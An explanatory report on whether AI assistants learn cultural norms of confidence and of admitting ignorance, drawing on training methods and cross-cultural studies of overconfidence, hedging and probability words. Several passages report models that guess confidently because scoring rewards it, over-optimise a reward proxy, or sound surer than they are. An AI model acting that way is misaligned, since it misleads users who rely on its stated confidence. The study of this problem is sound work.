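# Whether AI assistants learn cultural norms of trustworthiness from their training data and human feedback

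## What the claim says and how an assistant is trained

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. They learn how to answer from a very large collection of text and from judgements by people, and lately by other AI systems, about which answers are better. Both the text and the judgements may come from some communities more than others. A norm of trustworthiness is a shared expectation about how a credible person speaks, including how sure to sound and when to admit not knowing, and these norms may differ between communities. The question is whether assistants have picked up the norms of particular cultures and now apply them to everyone. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, for instance, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) worry that English habits of overconfidence could spread into a model's answers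 in other languages.

Suppose three people are asked what year the Suez Canal opened. The first replies "It opened in 1869", the second "I think it was 1869", and the third "I don't know". The first reply is a plain statement. The second contains a hedge, a word or phrase that marks doubt (the opposite is a booster, such as "definitely"). The third is an abstention. Listeners who agree about the date may still differ over which person to ask next time, because they bring different expectations to the same words. Some will take the plain statement as a sign that the speaker knows the subject. Others will hear "I think" as ordinary politeness and ignore it. Others may think best of the speaker who abstained, because the answers that person does give are probably more reliable.

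### Being sure, sounding sure and being believed

How sure a person is, how sure they sound and how much credit listeners give them are three separate things. People sound unsure for many reasons besides doubt. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) review research on human speakers in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* and report that people hedge more when speaking to someone of higher status, such as a manager or a parent, and when the consequences are serious. They also report that people use boosters, words that express certainty, to persuade. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, describe an extreme case from classical Chinese texts, in which a court official opens with the formula "this foolish minister does not know" and then gives a detailed and confident answer.

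According to Ulmer and colleagues, people use and understand the word "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%. Their review also cites experiments in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility once they proved wrong, while speakers who hedged kept more of it. A speaker's credibility therefore depends partly on whether the listener finds out the truth, which matters a lot when the listener is a rater judging an assistant's answer.

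All three have counterparts in an assistant. The probability that the model assigns to an answer corresponds roughly to being sure, and the wording corresponds to sounding sure. The credit corresponds to reliance, which means that a user acts on the answer without checking it. A model's wording, too, can change independently of its probabilities. Ulmer and colleagues put 250 trivia questions to six commercial assistants and varied the imagined relationship between speaker and listener. In a neutral setting, most of the assistants stated their confidence in words only, in numbers only or not at all. When they answered the same questions as a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. Assistants have evidently absorbed some social conventions about doubt, though this experiment cannot show whose conventions they are.

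Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. A person who gives 100 answers at 70% confidence is well calibrated if 70 of them are right. If only 50 are right, the person is overconfident by 20 percentage points. When confidence varies, researchers group the answers by confidence level, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If an assistant gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 75 right, then gives 100 at 60% and gets 55 right, the gaps are 15 and 5 points, and the calibration error is 10 points.

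A speaker can be perfectly calibrated and still useless, for example by answering yes-or-no questions with a coin toss and always saying "fifty-fifty". Calibration also doesn't determine how speakers should word their confidence. Two people who are both 70% sure of a date may say "1869" and "perhaps 1869", and whether either has spoken improperly depends on their listeners' norms for how a credible person speaks.

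### From a collection of text to an assistant

Developers train an assistant in stages, and a norm could enter at several of them. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the collections behind leading models contain an immense number of examples from across the internet, which teams filter to remove harmful material and duplicates. The resulting base model continues text and does not behave like an assistant. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, completes the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has gone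 through the later stages of training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

A base model also learns to produce the hedges and admissions of ignorance in its training text, but learning when to produce them is harder. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that pretraining pushes a model towards false statements even if the text contains no errors and includes many abstentions. Facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, are the clearest case. In a simplified setting, the share of invented answers is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the base model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays. A model can therefore state a wrong date confidently even if cultural norms play no part.

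Next, developers train the model on example answers, which it learns to imitate piece by piece, so the people who wrote the examples influence its tone. Ulmer and colleagues counted markers of certainty (boosters) and doubt (hedges) in 10,000 entries from each of four public collections of these examples. Boosters outnumbered hedges in three of the four. In most of the collections, however, neutral or ambiguous expressions were the largest group, so the imbalance is weaker than it appears from the booster and hedge counts alone.

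Next, raters compare two or more answers to the same question and choose the better one. Their recorded choices form the preference data, which developers use to train a reward model. This model gives any answer a score that estimates how strongly raters would prefer it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the assistant more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score highly.

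Lambert describes preference training as largely about style. It works on whole answers and teaches the model which replies to avoid as well as which to prefer. If raters share an expectation about how sure a good answer should sound, the model could easily learn it at this stage. Lambert also cautions that the reward is at best a proxy for what developers want, and that training can optimize for it too much. A slight preference among raters for confident answers could in principle become a fixed habit of the assistant.

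Two newer kinds of feedback rely less on human raters. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model judges the answers, sometimes against written principles or a checklist for the particular question. That model may pass on preferences from its own training, which makes their origin harder to trace. The other kind uses questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result. The program does not judge phrasing, but the developers still choose how it scores "I don't know."

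### Four links in the claim

The claim that assistants have learned cultural norms of trustworthiness is really a chain of four claims, and each of them can fail separately.

1. **Norms differ between cultures.** If people everywhere expected the same of a credible speaker, an assistant would have nothing specifically cultural to learn. Differences in phrasing alone would not be enough here, since listeners may simply discount them.
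2. **The text and the raters carry some norms more than others.** This seems likely, but a collection mostly in English still mixes encyclopaedias, forums, court records and novels, and these may have little in common in the way they treat doubt.
3. **Training passes the dominant norm on.** A later stage can overwrite an earlier one, and a developer's written rules can overrule the taste of the raters.
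4. **The assistant's behaviour follows that norm and not something else.** An assistant that rarely admits ignorance may be following a culture of confident speech. It may also be behaving like a student in an exam where blanks score nothing.

Evidence for one link does little to support the next. For example, a finding that most raters live in one country shows who is represented, but not whether their expectations influenced the assistant. In the most direct test, researchers would measure the norms of two groups of raters, then train a separate reward model on each group's choices, use each reward model to train a copy of the same base model, and compare how often the resulting assistants hedge and abstain. Most of the evidence covers only one link or two adjacent ones.

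### Rival explanations

Four other explanations predict much of the same behaviour. The simplest is that people of all cultures like confident speakers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traces the overconfidence of language models to RLHF and to annotators' bias against expressed uncertainty, which fits this explanation and the cultural one equally well. Comparing raters from different cultures could distinguish the two. If all groups mark down hedged answers to the same degree, the preference is general. If the penalty varies between groups in line with independently measured norms, that supports the cultural explanation.

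A second rival explanation is scoring that rewards guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025; the preprint of the article on accuracy scoring) compares two imaginary models with the same knowledge, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, the model that guesses scores higher, because even a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. On SimpleQA, a real test made up of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Grading answers on a scale does not necessarily help. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to WildBench, a test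 with a ten-point scale, whose marking guide still seems to place "I don't know" below a fair answer with minor fabrications.

Changing the scoring rule while keeping the text and the raters the same can separate the effect of scoring from that of culture. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and an abstention scores zero, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points set this threshold at 50%, 75% and 90%. Kalai and colleagues added rules with these thresholds to the SimpleQA questions and gave them to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, which would not be expected from a fixed cultural habit. At the two highest thresholds, however, all four still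 guessed so often that always abstaining would have scored higher.

Scoring during training can also change how often a model declines to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on automatically checked answers with a separate reward for "I don't know", and reports that the size of this reward directly controls the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. Scoring explains missing hedges less completely, because a grader who looks only for the right year will give "I think it was 1869" the same mark as "1869".

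Raters may also favour confident answers because they cannot check the facts. Someone who does not know when the canal opened can judge an answer by little except its tone, and Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to identify a model's wrong answers. To test this explanation, researchers could give raters the correct answer or recruit experts. If the preference for confident phrasing then disappears, it came from ignorance of the facts. It looks more like a norm if it persists among equally well-informed raters and differs between cultures.

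The remaining rival explanation applies to comparisons across languages. Models' accuracy and calibration vary by language, so a difference in overconfidence between, say, English and German may reflect skill. A fair comparison would use questions that the model answers equally well in both languages. If the difference disappears on those questions, it was due to skill; otherwise it needs another explanation, and culture is only one possibility. The rival explanations can also operate together and alongside a cultural norm. For example, raters who cannot check facts may rely on the signs of credibility that their own culture has taught them.

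### Country, language and culture

Country, language and culture are different units, and most studies measure only one of them. Spanish is an official language in some twenty countries, and Switzerland has four national languages. A survey comparing residents of Japan and the United States measures differences between countries, while an experiment that asks an assistant the same question in Japanese and in English measures differences between languages. Culture, in the sense of shared expectations about credible speech, may follow national boundaries, linguistic boundaries or neither. Professions also have their own conventions. Ulmer and colleagues note that speakers in medicine and intelligence analysis tend to prefer numbers to words when they state uncertainty.

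Genre can also be mistaken for culture. Chen and colleagues tested Japanese base models that almost never expressed doubt, and attributed this to the encyclopaedic style of Wikipedia in the training text rather than to how Japanese speakers talk. The user experiments in *Relying on the Unreliable* used English expressions and recruited only participants based in the United States, so a pattern in the data could be specific to Americans, common to English speakers, or common to people in general. Rathi and colleagues had the same bilingual people judge answers in two languages. Holding the person constant isolated the effect of language, but it provides little evidence about how people who live in different cultures would judge the same speaker.

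## Experiments on how sure people are and when they admit ignorance

If cultures have different norms for how sure a credible person sounds, people from those cultures may also differ in how sure they say they are of their answers to questions. Psychologists have compared countries in this way since the 1970s, mostly with a simple quiz. Each participant answers a two-choice question, such as whether London or New York is farther north, and states the probability that the answer is right. The scale runs from 50% to 100%, because someone who knows nothing can still guess correctly half the time.

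Overconfidence on this task is the average stated probability minus the proportion of correct answers. Suppose someone answers ten questions and states 100% for four of them, 80% for three and 60% for three. The average is 82%. If seven answers are right, the person is overconfident by 12 percentage points. If nine are right, the figure is −8 points and the person is underconfident. Unlike in the calibration error described earlier, gaps in opposite directions can cancel out, so a person who is too sure at 100% and not sure enough at 60% may score zero.

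The figure also depends heavily on how hard the questions are. People tend to be most overconfident on hard questions and are sometimes underconfident on easy ones, so a quiz that is harder for one country's participants will make them look more overconfident. Participants also cannot abstain, so someone with no idea still has to pick an answer and mark 50%.

### China, Japan and the United States

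In *Probability Judgment Accuracy*, Yates, Zhu and colleagues (1989) trace this research to the psychologist Lawrence Phillips, who noticed in the 1960s that students from Asia in his American experiments gave unusual probability judgements. He and George Wright later compared British participants with Asian groups, including Malays, Indonesians and Hong Kong Chinese, and consistently found the Asian participants more overconfident.

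To see whether the difference extended to China and the United States, Yates and colleagues gave the same 29 questions to 62 people in Beijing, mostly psychology students, and to 44 students at the University of Michigan. They picked questions they expected to be equally hard for both groups, such as whether potatoes grow better in cool or warm climates. In Japan, 92 students at Hokkaido University answered 75 questions, some about Japan. The researchers compared these students with the other groups on sets of 29 questions of similar difficulty.

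| Median per participant | China | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 69.0% | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Overconfidence | 13.4 points | 7.2 points | 8.4 points |

The Chinese participants knew about as much as the Americans but were almost twice as overconfident. They said they were 100% sure of nearly half their answers, and about 83% of those answers were right. When they said they were 70% sure, they were right 54.5% of the time. The Japanese and American students did not differ reliably on any measure.

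Overconfidence is only one part of judging probabilities well. Yates and colleagues also scored each judgement by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if right and 0.49 if wrong, and lower scores are better. Guessing every time and marking 50% gives 0.25. Over all answers, the Chinese participants averaged 0.226 and the Americans 0.220, which is practically the same. To find out how two groups with such different confidence reached the same score, the researchers split it into parts:

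average score = *p*(1 − *p*) + miscalibration − discrimination

Here *p* is the proportion of correct answers. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of answers given that probability that were right. Discrimination measures how much the share of right answers varies between stated probabilities. Miscalibration added 0.029 to the Chinese score and 0.014 to the American one, while discrimination subtracted 0.021 and 0.013. The Chinese participants stated probabilities that were too high, but their probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the Americans' did. A listener who knew about this habit could correct for it by reading "100%" as roughly 83%, but a foreigner who didn't would be misled. Yates and colleagues consider such misunderstandings between countries almost inevitable.

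In another experiment, 60 Chinese and 54 American students estimated 20 quantities, such as the length of the Yangtze for the Chinese group. For each quantity, they gave a range that should contain the true value 98% of the time, so the true value should have fallen outside the range in only 2% of cases. For quantities that already had a value, it fell outside in 59.8% of cases for the Chinese students and 53.8% for the Americans. For future quantities, such as the temperature in a named city a few days later, the figures were 53.2% and 41.4%. Both groups were far too confident, and the difference between them was small by comparison, which fits the idea that overconfidence is a general human tendency that varies somewhat by country.

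### Really surer, or just marking higher numbers?

The Chinese participants may have been surer of their answers, or they may have had a different habit of filling in the scale. Only such a habit would resemble a norm about how sure to sound. Yates, Lee and Bush (1997) took up this question in *General Knowledge Overconfidence*. If the high numbers were only a habit, they should fall when accuracy is rewarded. Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues (2018), in *Overconfidence is universal?*, report that incentives made no difference to the Chinese participants in that study, while the Americans became more overconfident. This counts against a mere habit among the Chinese participants. It also suggests that the size of the national difference partly reflects how the Americans respond without incentives.

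Most of the proposed explanations also concern what people think and have little to do with how they speak. Wright and his colleagues suggested that Westerners think in degrees of certainty and Asians more in absolutes. This is hard to accept because Japanese students answered like the Americans, even though Japan shares parts of its written language and some philosophical and religious traditions with China. Yates and colleagues thought the explanation might lie in present social conditions, such as a demand for numerical precision in technologically oriented societies.

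*The Cultural Differences in Overconfidence* (Ye, Liu and Xu, 2018) reviews an explanation based on schooling. When people choose between two answers, they look for reasons for and against each, and their confidence depends on the balance. American schools encourage students to challenge views, including their own, so American students find more reasons against their first thought. Chinese schools put more weight on memory and inherited knowledge, so their students mostly find reasons in favour. If this is correct, the Chinese participants really were surer, and the quiz measured a difference in reasoning. The quiz would then be poor evidence for a difference in norms of trustworthiness, although a habit of reasoning could still affect what people write.

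The pattern also changes with the type of question. According to Ye and colleagues, studies using general-knowledge questions consistently found participants from Eastern cultures more overconfident, while studies of practical situations, such as forecasting the weather, share prices or game results, found either that Westerners were more overconfident or that there was no difference. Ye and colleagues know of no agreed explanation for the reversal. *Overconfidence in memory of brand information* (2001) reports another exception, for memory. Its Chinese participants did not overestimate how accurately they could recall information, and their confidence followed their accuracy more closely than that of the Western participants. This closer match agrees with the good discrimination that Yates and colleagues found in Beijing, but without the overconfidence.

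### Ranking oneself and being sure of the rank

Psychologists use "overconfidence" for several things. A driver who believes she is better than 90% of drivers, when she is better than only 40%, overrates her rank. A driver who is certain he is exactly average, with almost no evidence for it, is too sure of his estimate even though he doesn't think too highly of himself. This second error is called overprecision, and the two-choice quiz comes closer to measuring it than to measuring a high opinion of oneself.

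Muthukrishna and colleagues measured both in four groups of students: 66 Canadians of European descent and 63 of East Asian descent at the University of British Columbia, 109 students in Hong Kong, and 81 at Hokkaido University, where Yates and colleagues had also recruited. The students took a mathematics test and an empathy test, in which they identified emotions from photographs of eyes. Before and after each test, they predicted their rank among the participants at their university.

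To make a prediction, a student spread ten coins over ten boxes, each representing a tenth of the ranking. Someone who expected to come slightly above the middle might put four coins in the box for the 60th to 69th percentiles and the rest on either side. The average position of the coins gave the predicted rank, and the researchers subtracted the actual rank from it. A narrower spread of coins meant that the student was more certain. In half of the conditions the coins were real money, and students could keep those they had put in the correct box for one prediction drawn at random. In the other half, students used worthless tokens.

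The familiar contrast between cultures appeared when students used tokens and predicted their rank before taking the empathy test. European Canadians overrated their rank by 10.5 percentile points, East Asian Canadians by 11.1 and Hong Kong students by 6.3. Japanese students underrated theirs by 2.5 points, an error that was not statistically significant. With real coins, all four groups overrated themselves by similar amounts on the same prediction (13.7, 10.9, 10.1 and 8.9 points, in the same order). The usual stereotype was almost reversed after the mathematics test, again with real coins. Both Canadian groups were close to accurate, while the Hong Kong students overrated themselves by 5.2 points and the Japanese students by 8.6.

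Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that East Asians may judge themselves harshly to improve, but recognize that they are being too critical when money is involved. This would be closer to a social convention than anything the two-choice quiz revealed. However, the evidence that payment affects cultures differently is weaker than it looks. Payment clearly widened the gap between the Japanese students' predicted and actual ranks, and had no clear effect on that gap in the other groups. But the Japanese students' predictions rose by only 3.7 points, which may be due to chance, and they did worse on the empathy test when paid. In an analysis of all four groups, the difference between the Japanese and European Canadian responses to payment could easily have been due to chance (the interval runs from about −5 to +21 points). There is stronger evidence that the type of test matters more to some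 groups than to others.

Certainty followed a different pattern. The Canadians concentrated their coins in a few boxes, and the Hong Kong students spread theirs most widely, especially when the coins were real. So the group culturally closest to the participants in Beijing was the least sure on this task. However, the payment rule rewards students for putting every coin in the most likely box even if they feel uncertain, so a narrow spread may show a willingness to gamble rather than certainty. Across all participants, overrating one's rank did not correlate with certainty about it, which makes it doubtful that a single trait of confidence explains both.

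Muthukrishna and colleagues did not repeat the two-choice quiz, so their experiment does not overturn the 1989 result, which the review by Ye and colleagues found repeated in other studies. Chinese participants are probably more overconfident than Americans on general-knowledge questions of this type. The similarity between Japanese and American participants on the same quiz is less certain because it rests on fewer people, but no later data contradict it. The experiment does count against inferring from the quiz that people from one country bring the same level of confidence to every task. The claim that Japanese people are modest about their abilities also needs care, because the Japanese students overrated their rank when the researchers paid them for accuracy.

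### Admitting ignorance

A person can be unsure and still answer, so measuring how sure people are doesn't show how willing they are to say "I don't know". Far fewer studies have compared countries on this willingness. *Cultural Differences in Answerability Judgments* (Karlsson and Allwood, 2018) comes closest. It surveyed 600 people each in China, India and Sweden, asking six difficult questions, including whether radiation from mobile phones is dangerous, whether the polar ice will melt within 500 years and whether there is now a safe way to store nuclear waste. Participants could choose "yes", "no", "I don't know, but I am sure somebody else knows" or "nobody can answer that question", and after each choice they rated how sure they were that it was correct, from 0 to 100%.

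Swedes chose "nobody can answer that question" more often than Chinese and Indian participants on all six questions, and few of the Asian participants chose it. The smallest difference was between Sweden and China on whether electric cars are better for the environment (a correlation between country and answer of about 0.10), and the largest was between Sweden and India on the polar ice (about 0.24). These differences are real but fairly small. Swedes were also less sure of their choices on every question except the one about nuclear waste.

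This measures admissions of ignorance somewhat indirectly. "Nobody can answer that question" is a claim about the limits of human knowledge, and someone may make it with great confidence. The ordinary admission, "I don't know, but I am sure somebody else knows", counted as a judgement that the question had an answer. Karlsson and Allwood compare the countries only on the "nobody can answer" option, so a country whose people readily admit personal ignorance but trust experts would look the same as one whose people always answer yes or no. The distinction is important for AI assistants because one that says "I don't have that information" is following a different norm from one that says "science has not settled this".

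Karlsson and Allwood suggest several reasons for the difference. People in China and India may have more faith in what a group can achieve together, and may therefore expect somebody to have the answer. They may also consider a wider range of associations and so think of more ways to find out. Concern about losing face could discourage them from calling a question unanswerable, and more authoritarian schooling could teach them that questions have answers. The survey tested none of these explanations. Concern about face would be a norm of trustworthiness in the sense used here, because it involves what a speaker stands to lose by admitting ignorance, whereas faith in collective effort is a belief about the world.

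The samples also differ in how participants were recruited and in the share of women. A marketing research firm recruited the Chinese participants, and the Swedes had volunteered for psychological research. The Indian participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Women made up 72% of the Swedish sample and 19% of the Indian one. Muthukrishna and colleagues found that men were generally more confident in their predictions than women, so some of the Swedes' lower confidence may be due to the high share of women in the sample rather than to culture.

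Questions about things that do not exist avoid one of these difficulties, because any claim to know about them is false. The PISA 2012 survey of 15-year-olds included three invented terms in a list of mathematical concepts and asked students how well they knew each one. Jerrim, Parker and Shure (2019), in *Bullshitters*, used the answers of over 40,000 students in nine English-speaking countries and found substantial differences between countries, with American and Canadian students claiming the most knowledge. The countries share a language, so the language itself cannot explain the differences. But a student who ticks "know it well" on a form may speak differently to a teacher or a friend. Rates of "don't know" in international opinion surveys have a further problem, since they depend on whether the questionnaire offers that answer and how hard the interviewer presses for another.

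Silence is also ambiguous. In *The Universality of Conversational Postulates* (1976), the anthropologist Elinor Keenan described speakers in Madagascar who regularly gave less information than their listeners wanted. News was scarce, so having it gave a person some standing, and a speaker who made a definite claim risked blame if it caused trouble. An outsider might mistake this vagueness for ignorance or doubt. Where people expect it, withholding an answer need not damage a speaker's credibility, and listeners learn little from it about what the speaker knows.

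### Who took part, in which language and when

Most of the evidence on confidence comes from a few hundred students at Peking University, Michigan, Hokkaido, Hong Kong and British Columbia. They had all passed demanding selection, so they may not represent the wider populations. In some older comparisons of British and Asian participants that Yates and colleagues describe, the difference also appeared among managers and clerical workers. It appeared whether participants answered in English or in their own language, so mistranslation is an unlikely cause.

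Percentages also avoid the need to translate "perhaps" or "probably", whose equivalents are used differently in Japanese, German and Mandarin. But people may still use the percentage scale differently, and small differences in procedure may matter. In the 1989 study, the Chinese participants saw each question on a projector in a single group session and chose from six percentages. The Americans worked through a booklet at their own pace and marked a line. The Japanese wrote down a number.

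The age of the data is a bigger concern. The Beijing participants answered in the 1980s, when far fewer Chinese people went to university and the economy was very different. If schooling or economic conditions caused their overconfidence, as the leading explanations propose, the effect could well have changed since. Much of the text on the internet is recent, so an AI assistant's training text would reflect today's habits more than those of the 1980s.

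Variation within countries is also large. In the experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues, population, type of test, payment and feedback together explained about 3% of the differences in how far people overrated their rank. Stable differences between individuals explained roughly ten times as much. The two Canadian groups resembled each other more than the East Asian Canadians resembled students in Japan, so ancestry is a poor guide to how people rate themselves. An assistant that adjusted its confidence to a user's nationality would often misjudge the individual.

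### A confident West and a modest East

Research on how people rate themselves supports the idea that Westerners are confident and East Asians modest. Muthukrishna and colleagues cite earlier studies in which East Asians were far less overconfident than Westerners, and some in which they underrated themselves. But Chinese participants were the more overconfident group on general-knowledge questions. These findings are compatible because someone who plays down their own achievements may still be entirely certain of an answer to a factual question.

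A more recent survey partly matches the research on self-ratings. Hoffmann and Anwar (2024), in *The Influence of Culture on the Lure of Choice, Mental Accounting*, surveyed 837 adults in Australia, China, Germany and the United States, with samples matched for age and sex. Chinese and German participants were significantly less overconfident than Americans. The measure combined participants' ratings of how well they make decisions in general, their ratings of how likely they are to cause a car crash rather than be in one caused by somebody else, and a range they gave for the number of McDonald's restaurants in the world. The first two concern people's opinions of their own ability, about which Japanese students also seemed modest when they were not paid. The researchers did not test decision-making or driving, so accurate high ratings would still count as overconfidence. The result also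 does not separate East from West, since Germans scored lower than Americans too.

Other comparisons also show differences within the West and within Asia. In a 1981 experiment cited by Yates and colleagues, 93% of American drivers but only 69% of Swedish drivers thought they were more skilful than the median driver in the room. Swedes were also the most willing to say that nobody knows the answer in Karlsson and Allwood's survey. On general-knowledge questions, Japanese results resemble American ones, while Chinese results resemble those of the Southeast Asian groups. There is reasonable evidence that populations differ in stated confidence and in willingness to call a question unanswerable, but they do not divide into a confident West and a modest East. A study that tests AI assistants only for "Western" confidence would be testing for a norm that these experiments did not find.

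Overconfidence scores may also exaggerate regional differences in how sure people sound. In *Overconfidence across world regions*, Stankov and Lee (2014) compared people from 33 nations on a test of cognitive ability and on their confidence in their answers. The regions differed more in their test scores than in their confidence, so overconfidence was greatest where scores were lowest. If two groups both state 70% confidence on average, but one gets 65% of the answers right and the other gets 50%, the first is overconfident by 5 points and the second by 20. A listener who couldn't check the answers would hear no difference between them. Similarly, a model learning from what they write can pick up how sure they sound without learning how often they are right.

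## Studies of how languages state certainty and which speakers are believed

People usually express certainty with words like "probably", "I believe" and "it seems" rather than percentages, and these words appear in an AI assistant's training text. Communities may differ in how they use these words and in how much they believe speakers who use them. An assistant could learn differences in usage from text alone, but it would learn differences in which speakers are believed mainly from the raters who choose between answers.

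### Doubt, courtesy and the speaker's source

English speakers mostly express doubt by adding words to a sentence, such as a verb ("I think the canal opened in 1869"), a modal verb ("it may have opened in 1869") or an adverb ("it probably opened in 1869"). They add boosters such as "certainly" and "I am sure" to express certainty. A speaker can also express doubt without a hedge by giving a wider answer, as in "it opened in the 1860s". Teigen, a psychologist who reviews research on how the public understands such statements, treats the two methods as complementary. A forecaster can say how likely rain is, or say that there will be 0–4 mm of it. Counting only hedges misses the doubt expressed by wider answers.

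Some languages also have evidential marking, which is grammar that shows how the speaker knows something. English has none, so someone who says "John is at home" has to add words such as "I heard" to make clear whether they saw him, noticed his keys or heard about it from Mary. Japanese speakers can show the source with an ending on the verb. Filipović, Brown and Engelhardt describe two of these endings in *Evidentiality in L2 learners and native speakers of Japanese and English*. Speakers use *yoo* for something they saw or worked out from direct evidence, and *rashii* for something they know secondhand.

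| Japanese | Word for word | English |
|---|---|---|
| *Kanojo wa ressha de tabi o suru no ga suki deshita* | she / by train / travelling / liked | She liked travelling by train |
| *Soko ni nani ka iru yoo deshita* | there / something / is / looked like | There seemed to be something there |
| *Saru ni wa shikashi saru nari no mokuteki ga aru rashikatta* | monkeys / but / own goal / exists / apparently (past) | But monkeys appeared to have their own goals |

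The sentence about the train is a plain statement. The other two have different endings in Japanese, but translators use "seem" or "appear" for both, so an English reader can't tell whether the speaker was there. The endings are optional, and Filipović and colleagues cite evidence that the distinction between them is fading in spoken Japanese.

An evidential does not always express doubt. Someone who heard the news from a trusted friend may use the second-hand ending and still be certain. Japanese speakers also use these endings out of courtesy, even for facts they know to be true, because a flat assertion may seem to impose on the listener. English hedges can likewise express doubt or courtesy. An employee who tells her manager "I think the figure might be wrong" may have checked it twice and be sure that it is.

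People may hedge because they are unsure or because they are being polite, and researchers can tell these apart if they know which statements are true. Hedges that express doubt should be more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Polite hedges should be about equally common in both, and more common when the listener has higher status.

### How often speakers hedge

In work from the 1990s that Filipović and colleagues review, the linguist Trent found that Japanese speakers used about twice as many evidential expressions as English speakers when passing on second-hand information. Trent offered a grammatical explanation. The Japanese verb comes at the end of the sentence, so a listener may hear most of a long sentence before learning that it is hearsay, and speakers therefore mark each sentence. An English speaker can say "I heard that" once and let it cover the rest of the story. Over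 five sentences, the Japanese speaker may use five markers and the English speaker one, even if both are equally sure.

Speakers also carry such habits into other languages. Even at an advanced level, English speakers who learn Japanese tend to begin a report with "according to" but leave out the ending that a Japanese listener expects. Their sentences are grammatical but inappropriate for the context. Rathi and colleagues worry that a model's English habits may similarly spread into its other languages.

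How often writers hedge can depend as much on the type of text as on the language. Hyland (2005), in *Stance and Engagement*, counted about 14.5 hedges and 5.8 boosters per 1,000 words in 240 English research articles. Articles in philosophy and marketing contained roughly twice as many hedges as those in engineering, a ratio similar to the one Trent found between Japanese and English.

A fair comparison therefore has to use the same type of text in both languages. *Hedging and Boosting in Abstracts of Applied Linguistics Articles* (Hu and Cao, 2011) compared 649 abstracts from eight journals and found markedly more hedges in the English-medium journals than in the Chinese-medium ones. This agrees with the quizzes in which Chinese participants stated higher percentages than Americans. However, academics write abstracts partly to satisfy editors, so the difference may come from the journals'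 conventions.

Filipović and colleagues cite research in which German speakers used indirectness for politeness much less than British speakers did. In these rough comparisons, English speakers hedge more than Chinese or German speakers and less than Japanese speakers. Like the quizzes, the comparisons fit poorly with the idea of a confident West. Among English speakers, Americans tend to be more direct than the British.

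Even Japanese speakers are not always indirect. In one test cited by Filipović and colleagues, participants filled in the missing lines of a dialogue, and Japanese participants writing in Japanese were more direct than Americans. Other researchers found that Japanese speakers of English could sound too direct, or even rude. Hedging evidently depends a great deal on the situation, which an average for a whole language does not show.

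### What readers take probability words to mean

Two communities could use "probably" equally often and mean different things by it. This matters in accounting because standards use such words to specify, for instance, when a company must record an expected loss. Doupnik and Richter's *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions* compares the probabilities that American and German-speaking accountants assigned to a list of terms from international standards. The Americans read the terms in English. Some of the German speakers read them in German translation, others in the original English, and a few in both.

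Translation cannot explain a difference between the numbers Americans and German speakers give for the same English word, but it probably explains a difference between the numbers German speakers give for an English word and its German equivalent. Doupnik and Richter found both differences for "virtually certain". Americans put the English phrase at 91.75% on average and German speakers put it at 86.24%, but the German translation, *so gut wie sicher*, got 91.87%. The two differences cancelled out, so an American reading the standard in English and a German reading it in translation would understand almost the same thing.

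Doupnik and Richter found that German speakers' and Americans' average readings differed reliably for nine of the 16 English terms, and that the German speakers gave the lower number for seven of these. They attribute such differences to what they call language-culture. However, the German speakers were reading a second language, and may have given cautious numbers because they were less sure what the words meant. In another part of the questionnaire, participants gave a range of probabilities for some terms. For "probable", the range averaged 22.4 percentage points wide for German speakers reading English. It averaged 16.8 for German speakers reading *wahrscheinlich*, close to the Americans' 15.9.

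The evidence of a cultural difference is better for "expected" and "not probable", because German speakers differed from Americans whether they read the words in English or in German. The same was true of two of the three translations of "no longer probable". By contrast, the Americans put "probable" and "likely" at about 71%, and the German translations received similar numbers. The German-speaking accountants came from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and nationality made almost no difference among them, according to Doupnik and Richter, although only eight were Austrian.

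Differences between individuals were much larger than most of these differences between groups. Among the Americans, Doupnik and Richter report standard deviations from 9.7 points for "reasonable assurance" to 23.5 for "no longer probable", while the gap between the groups for "virtually certain" was 5.5 points. Laypeople vary even more widely. Juanchich (2020) notes that some people take "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance and others a 50% chance. Context also changes the meaning. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which people read "possible" as more probable when it referred to deafness than to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common.

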